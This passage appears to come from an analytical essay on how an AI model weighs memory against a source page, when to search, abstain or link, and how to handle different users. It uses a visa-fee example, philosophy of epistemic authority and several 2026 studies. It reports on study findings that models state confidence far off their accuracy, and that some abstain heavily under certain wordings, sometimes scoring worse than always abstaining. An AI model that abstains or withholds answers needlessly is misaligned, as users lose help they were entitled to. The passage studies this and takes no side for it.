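An assistant might answer, "The fee depends on how long you're staying and where you apply from. On the official fee page, it's in the row for your visa type, under the column for applications from abroad." This explanation is useful on its own and also makes the page easier to read. If the explanation raised g from 0.9 to 0.97, the link would be worth 0.53 instead of 0.36.

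Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, similarly find that when agents store information from past tasks, a stored pointer can make the exact answer take less work to recover, even if the pointer contains none of the answer.

Splitting can backfire if the explanation feels complete and fewer people open the link. In this example, u would have to fall from 0.6 to below 0.22 before a link-only answer did better. A more serious risk is putting a claim in the wrong part. For example, a government can abolish a half-price discount for children on the same day it raises the price, but "Children pay half" sounds like part of how the fee works. The second step matters most for claims like this, because the model may be confident in them and nothing prompts the user to check.

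### When the model remembers a change that the page doesn't show

The comparison so far has treated memory and the source as alternatives, but an assistant that has opened a page has both, and they may disagree. Philosophers debate a similar question about how people should respond to what an expert tells them.

In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) defends the preemption view, which she adapts from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. On this view, an authority's belief gives a person a reason that replaces their other reasons instead of adding to them. They still have those other reasons but don't weigh them. Zagzebski accepts that a GPS system can be an authority, so an official fee page could presumably be one too.

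Raz's main argument is about track records. Suppose a page is right on 95 of 100 yes-or-no questions, a model's memory is right on 80, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 23 questions, and the page will be right on 19 of those. If the model can't identify the other four, it does best by always following the page, because sometimes using its memory instead would leave it with fewer than 95 correct answers.

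In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey (2018) defends the opposing total-evidence view, on which an expert's word is one piece of evidence to weigh with everything else. She compares experts to advisors, like the expert witnesses whose testimony a jury has to assess. She gives two replies to the track-record argument. First, a person can follow an expert every time because the expert's word outweighs their other evidence, without replacing it. Second, they can do better than always following the expert by making an exception when they know the expert is wrong.

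Defenders of preemption reply that an authority can lose its status, as a doctor would by prescribing 4,000 pills an hour. Lackey objects that a patient can recognise the advice as absurd only by comparing it with what they already know, which is a way of weighing evidence.

Suppose a model's training data includes a May announcement that a visa fee will rise from $100 to $120 on 1 July. In December, the model opens the official page, which still lists $100. On a simple preemption view, the model should answer $100 and ignore its memory.

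On the total-evidence view, the answer depends on how reliable the page and the memory are. Suppose the announcement alone makes it 80% likely that the fee rose. Governments sometimes cancel planned rises, and the model may have the details wrong. Suppose also that by December there is a 90% chance that the owner would have updated the page after a rise. The page would then show $100 in 10% of the cases in which the fee rose and in all the cases in which it didn't. The chance that the fee rose is

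(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.29

The page is therefore probably right, and $100 is the better answer on both views. But if the model has opened a saved copy from April, the copy would show $100 whether or not the fee later rose, so it isn't evidence against a rise. The chance that the fee rose stays at 80%, and $120 is the better answer.

A limited form of preemption, which Constantin and Grundmann defend in *Epistemic Authority*, can also handle the April copy. They argue that an authority's belief normally gives a layperson reason to think the authority has already evaluated the layperson's evidence better than the layperson did. The page's owner can't have considered a May announcement in April, so the model has no such reason to set its memory aside.

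The philosopher Arnon Keren notes that a person who disagrees with an expert can also suspend judgement. Zagzebski replies that following the authority, including when it suspends judgement, still gives the better record. But she accepts that someone who hates falsehood more than they love truth, which here means their H is greater than their V, should withhold belief more often. The applicant's H is 3, so an answer has to be at least 75% likely before the assistant states it flatly. Given the live page, $100 is only 71% likely, so the assistant should look for confirmation that the rise went ahead. If it finds none, it should give the page's figure and mention the announcement.

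The assistant should present the announcement as something to check. Lackey describes an oncologist who tells a patient that he has cancer, knowing only that a competent colleague made the diagnosis. The diagnosis is right, but Lackey argues that the oncologist shouldn't flatly assert it because she can't answer questions about it. A model that remembers a fee rise but not its source is in much the same position.

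The most practical rule for an assistant is to follow the official page unless the dates show that the copy it opened is older than the change it remembers. Raz's argument is strongest for someone who weighs evidence badly, as models often did in the experiments with false statements, though the larger models were much better at comparing two stated dates.

### Can a model estimate its own chance of being right?

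The hardest number to supply is p. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rate its confidence from 0 to 1 in its answers to questions about little-known subjects. Its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.618 on average. A correction fitted to the model's past answers cut the gap to 0.029.

Better estimates slightly improved the model's decisions. In this test, a right answer earned 1 point, or less if the model used a lookup, and a wrong answer earned 0. The model averaged 0.226 points when it never looked anything up, 0.213 when it always did, and 0.283 when it chose for itself. Choosing for itself with the corrected estimate raised its average to 0.293.

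The arithmetic may not be the obstacle. Ding and colleagues also gave the model a puzzle in which one of three boxes held a prize and checking a box reduced the prize. When the model had the probabilities and could reason in writing first, it made the best choices in 94% of games, compared with 20% without written reasoning.

Moon's results are less encouraging, because the wording of the instruction affected abstention far more than the stakes did. He told 12 versions of small open models how confident they had to be before answering. When he also told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the average abstention rate at a threshold of 75% rose from 20% to 91%. Under that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made almost no difference. Larger commercial models in an earlier study abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% they scored worse than a model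 that always abstains. A developer therefore can't rely on a model to apply V and H correctly just because its instructions include them.

A separate program can make the decision instead. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a checker that estimates whether an answer from the model Qwen3-14B is right and blocks it if the estimate is below the threshold. They compared it with a simpler filter that uses the original model's own assessment of its answers. On one set of trivia questions, 30.9% were answered with the checker, compared with 20.2% with the filter, and the share of those answers that were wrong was 14.5%, compared with 23.0%. On a second set, the checker still did worse than always abstaining, so a method that estimates p well for one kind of question may estimate it poorly for another.

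Deciding whether to search is harder still, because it depends on q as well as p. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, asked models to describe 500 people, places and other subjects from real chats, and scored the descriptions' accuracy from 0 to 1.

| How GPT-5.5 used search | Share of questions searched | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0.85 |
| Always | 100% | 0.86 |
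| When the model chose to | 32% | 0.85 |
| Only when it improved the score | 39% | 0.94 |

Always searching raised the average score by only 0.01, so on questions like these the choice to search has to depend on the individual question. The last row overstates what a good rule could achieve, because it takes the better of the two scores after both are known. GPT-5.5's answers vary between attempts, so picking the better of two would raise the average even if searching did nothing. The harm from needless searches was clearer with GPT-OSS-120B. Searching improved 44% of the descriptions that were weak without it, but made 32% of the strong ones worse.

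Wu and colleagues then trained small programs on the open models' internal activations. These programs usually predicted whether a model needed help better than the model's own statements did, but they couldn't reliably predict whether a search would help. A search may find nothing useful, or the model may misuse the results.

A rough estimate of p is often enough. In the visa case, looking up the answer is better than relying on memory for any p below about 0.94, so the developer doesn't need to know whether p is 0.3 or 0.6. For facts that change, the developer can use the ageing formula to estimate p.

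### Different users and the people behind the source

H varies between users who type the same question. Suppose nine in ten people who ask about a visa fee are only budgeting and have an H of 0.2. The tenth is about to pay, would miss a deadline if the amount were wrong, and has an H of 30. The average H is about 3.2, and most of the harm falls on the few who are about to pay. A developer who sets the rule for a typical user will choose an H that is far too low.

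The assistant can sometimes ask what the user needs. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which an agent asks the user a question only if the expected benefit is greater than the effort of answering. In tests that included medical diagnosis and flight booking, the method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned rules. For a question about a fee, the assistant could ask, "Are you about to pay, or just planning?" This takes a few seconds to answer and could separate applicants from people who are planning. A split answer makes the question unnecessary, because it gives people who are planning an explanation and sends applicants to the current fee.

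A single H also hides differences in how harmful mistakes are. A child's dose that is slightly too low may leave a fever untreated for a few hours, while one that is far too high can poison the child. If a model tends to err in one direction, H should reflect the harm of that error, not an average across both directions.

The formula also leaves out the people who maintain the source. To include them, a developer can add a term m for the benefit that one visit brings them, which makes a link-only answer worth

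u(gV − (1 − g)H + m)

This rarely changes the best response to a single question. In the visa case, a link-only answer is better than looking up the fee only if m is more than 0.65, meaning that one visit is worth about two thirds as much to the maintainer as the right fee is to the applicant. That is implausible for an official fee page.

For a site like Wikipedia, lost visits add up over millions of answers and could lower q for everyone who asks later. A calculation for a single question today leaves those people out, so the developer has to consider them when setting a general policy on links and payments to sources.
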